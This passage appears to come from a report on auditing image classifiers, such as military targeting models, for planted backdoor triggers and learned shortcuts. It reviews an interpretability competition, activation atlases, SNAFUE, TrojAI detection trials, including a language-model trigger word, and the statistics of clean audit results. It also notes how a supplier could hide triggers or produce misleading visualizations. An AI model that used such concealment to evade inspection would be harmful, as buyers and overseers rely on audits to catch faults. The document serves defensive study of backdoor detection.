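The researchers then invited others to compete to do better on the same network. According to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition ran for six months, until March 2024, and offered 4,000 dollars for beating the 49 per cent record. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. The winner, by Yun and colleagues, improved the feature-level generator and set a new record. Between the two rounds, researchers found ways to help people recognise all the patch and natural triggers, but style triggers remained difficult to recognise.

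A second challenge was closer to a real review. The network contained four more faults, whose natural triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method and had one guess at each trigger, with no list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two teams found all four, two found three, and one, using SNAFUE, found only the spoon, so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Entrants did know that there were four faults, each triggered by a natural feature, and the competition apparently didn't hide which label each trigger produced.

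One of the two perfect entries, Angus Nicolson's TextCAVs, uses the network's internal activations. It adapts TCAV so that a reviewer needs only a concept's name, not photographs of it. A small trained layer converts CLIP's representation of a word such as "spoon" into a direction in the faulty network's activations, and the method then measures how much the "lawn mower" score rises along that direction. TextCAVs repeats the measurement on a clean network to identify suspicious concepts. For example, "spoon" would be suspicious if the sensitivity of "lawn mower" to it were 0.6 in the faulty network and 0.1 in the clean one, while its sensitivity to grass were 0.9 in both.

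Yun and colleagues also compared the faulty network with a clean one, so both perfect scores came from methods that use a clean network, which a defence buyer rarely has. An earlier version from the same contractor wouldn't be a substitute, because the comparison wouldn't reveal a shortcut that both versions learned from the same photographs.

Another entry shows what can happen without such a comparison. Tagade and Rumbelow generated images to represent a class, and found that simply maximising the class's logit brought out the strong features the network had learned normally and obscured the planted ones. They changed what the algorithm maximised, but the problem was still visible in their results. In a tank detector, generated images full of turrets could likewise hide a weaker dependence on dirt.

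### Mistakes predicted from an atlas

Researchers have also found mistakes that nobody planted by looking inside a network. The best-known case is Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An activation atlas is a map of the combinations of activations that occur in one layer. They built theirs from InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run a million photographs through the network and, for each one, record the activations at a single random position in the layer's grid.
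2. Arrange the million lists of activations on a flat map, so that similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the map into cells and average the lists in each cell.
4. Use feature visualization to draw an image for each average.
5. Estimate how much each average raises or lowers the logit of every class.

To compare two classes, they plotted the images by how much more each one supported the first class than the second. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", one image on the shark side seemed to combine a shark's white teeth and pink mouth with the red stitching on a baseball. This pattern supported "baseball" more than any other class. They guessed that the network used the same feature for sharks and baseballs, so they pasted a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball bigger, the label changed to "baseball".

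One feature could do both, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the photograph has logits of 6 for whale, 5 for shark and 0 for baseball, and each unit of the feature's activation adds 2 to shark and 4 to baseball. A small ball that activates the feature at 1 makes the logits 6, 7 and 4, so the model predicts shark. A large ball that activates it at 3 makes them 6, 11 and 12, so the model predicts baseball.

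Three things made the prediction possible. The atlas showed combinations of units that the network produces, so the researchers didn't have to interpret single polysemantic units. The estimated effect on each class indicated that the pattern favoured shark over whale. The pattern also resembled a familiar object, and because the network mixed the two meanings in one feature, the researchers could test the prediction by pasting in a photograph of that object.

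Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches produced the predicted label in about two out of five photographs, or about half if the researchers could pick the best size and corner. The researchers also tested patches of random noise to check that the effect didn't come from covering the animal. The strength of a patch's effect roughly matched its position on the map. Noodles, which lay nearer the middle of the plot for "frying pan" and "wok", were less effective at changing a pan's label.

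They chose these examples by hand, tested one network, and say that not every pair of classes reveals such a patch. An atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled photographs, so it will contain no trace of a planted trigger that appears in none of them. To use an atlas on a targeting model, a reviewer would have to build it from images like those the weapon will receive in use.

SNAFUE later automated part of this work. For all nine previously known pasted-object mistakes in ImageNet networks, including three from the atlas, it found real images that changed the label, without human help. It also found new mistakes in an ordinary ResNet-18. Adding a young child to a picture of a tandem bicycle could change the network's label to tricycle, probably because of the photographs it was trained on. But when Casper and colleagues put the four planted patches into SNAFUE's own library,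 its ten best images included the right patch in only two cases. SNAFUE also did poorly when the classes were unrelated. In a search for objects that would make the network mistake clothing for traffic, only one of 1,000 suggested images worked at least half the time.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

A brief search found no audit from 2025 or 2026 in which people used interpretability tools to look for faults in a vision model that they hadn't been told about, though it may have missed less visible work. Recent studies mostly test software rather than people, or start from a known trigger.

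*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) belongs to the second group. It finds a direction in the activations that corresponds to a planted fault and tests that direction by using it to remove the fault. But the search uses knowledge of the trigger, and the paper leaves searching without that knowledge to future work. The method in Arazzi and Nocera's *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) does not need the trigger. It runs automatically, without a human reviewer, and identifies the label that a planted fault leads to, provided the fault leaves a readable trace in the network. It can also abstain when the evidence is weak.

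The largest blind trials came from TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on its rounds, in which teams submitted software to tell clean models from infected ones, including image classifiers and object detectors. Because the rounds contained clean models, they could measure false alarms, which the twelve-fault test couldn't. Methods that reconstruct a trigger were arguably the most successful, and statistics on the weights worked best for small models when clean reference models were available. A detector that flags a model doesn't explain what the model does, and the programme found no way to be certain that a repaired model is clean.

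TrojAI researchers also tested sparse autoencoders on a planted fault, though in a language model. The trigger, which they knew from the start, was the word "playfully". They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of 12 layers, on one infected and one clean model, then compared the features active in texts with the trigger, with the decoy word "talkative" and with neither. A feature for the fault should have made the real trigger stand out in the infected model. In several layers the active features did differ more in the infected model, but they also differed between harmless texts, so the researchers couldn't conclude that the autoencoders had found the fault.

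### What a clean result is worth

Imagine 1,000 targeting models, 200 of which have a serious fault. A method finds half of the faults and never raises a false alarm. It flags 100 faulty models and passes the other 100, along with the 800 sound ones. A model that passes therefore still has a 100 in 900 chance of being faulty, or 11 per cent, down from 20. In general,

P(fault given a clean result) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

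where p is the chance of a fault before the search, d is the share of faults that the method finds and f is the share of sound models that it wrongly flags.

The reviewer's final estimate of the chance of a fault depends heavily on her starting estimate. A reviewer who remembers how many networks relied on the ground in MSTAR might start at 50 per cent, and the same clean result would lower her estimate to 33 per cent. To get from 20 per cent down to 1 per cent, a reviewer would need a method that finds 96 per cent of faults.

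She also has to know d, and twelve faults are too few to measure it well. If a method finds six of twelve, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 21 to 79 per cent, even if the twelve were a fair sample. A clean result would then leave a risk of 5 to 16 per cent.

A second search lowers the risk only if it finds faults that the first missed. If each method finds half of all faults and the two miss faults independently, only 50 of the 200 faulty models pass both searches, and the risk falls to 6 per cent. But if half of the faults involve objects and half involve the look of the whole image, and both methods find every fault of the first kind and none of the second, the second search finds nothing new and the risk stays at 11 per cent. The results of the twelve-fault test look more like the second case, since all nine methods together helped with objects and patches but not with styles.

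False alarms make a clean result slightly less reliable and a positive one much less reliable. If the method wrongly flags 30 per cent of sound models, it flags 240 of them along with the 100 faulty ones, so a flagged model has only a 29 per cent chance of being faulty. Before rejecting a flagged model, the reviewer has to confirm the fault on altered images, as Carter and colleagues did with the baseball.

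### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

The rate at which reviewers find planted faults applies to a weapon only if its real faults are about as hard to find. Casper and colleagues warn that planting usually creates a strong link between trigger and label, which may make planted faults much easier to find than real ones. The planted pairings are also strange, so a reviewer who sees forks in pictures generated for "cicada" will suspect a fault, while churned-up dirt in pictures generated for "tank" looks reasonable. A natural shortcut may also combine several weak cues that have no names. Reese and colleagues judge that, in language models, faults learned by accident are generally harder to detect than planted ones.

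The strength of the link may matter less than they suggest. In the twelve-fault test, style triggers worked 82 to 100 per cent of the time, and people almost never found them. Natural triggers worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, and people found them most easily. Recognisable objects seem easier to find even when their effect is weak, but people chose from words for natural triggers and from pictures for the other kinds, which could explain some of the difference. A dependence on haze, camera noise or the brightness of the ground is more like a style than an object, so people using these tools might miss it even if it were strong.

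In other ways, planted faults are harder to find. A planted trigger may never appear in ordinary photographs, whereas a shortcut learned from the training data affects many of them and can show up in a simple masking test. Someone who plants a fault in a weapon will try to hide it. Casper and colleagues used visible triggers because they were testing people, and they note that the most worrying triggers for security are those people can't see. A supplier who also altered the network to produce misleading visualizations would make the search even harder.

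A buyer can reduce the uncertainty by running her own trial. She could ask a separate team to prepare copies of a similar model, some sound and some with the kinds of faults she fears, including reliance on the ground and on the look of the whole image. Reviewers who don't know how many copies are faulty would then describe what they find in their own words, without the help of a list of options. Such a trial would be expensive. To measure a detection rate of around 50 per cent to within 10 percentage points, she would need about 96 planted faults, eight times as many as Casper and colleagues used.
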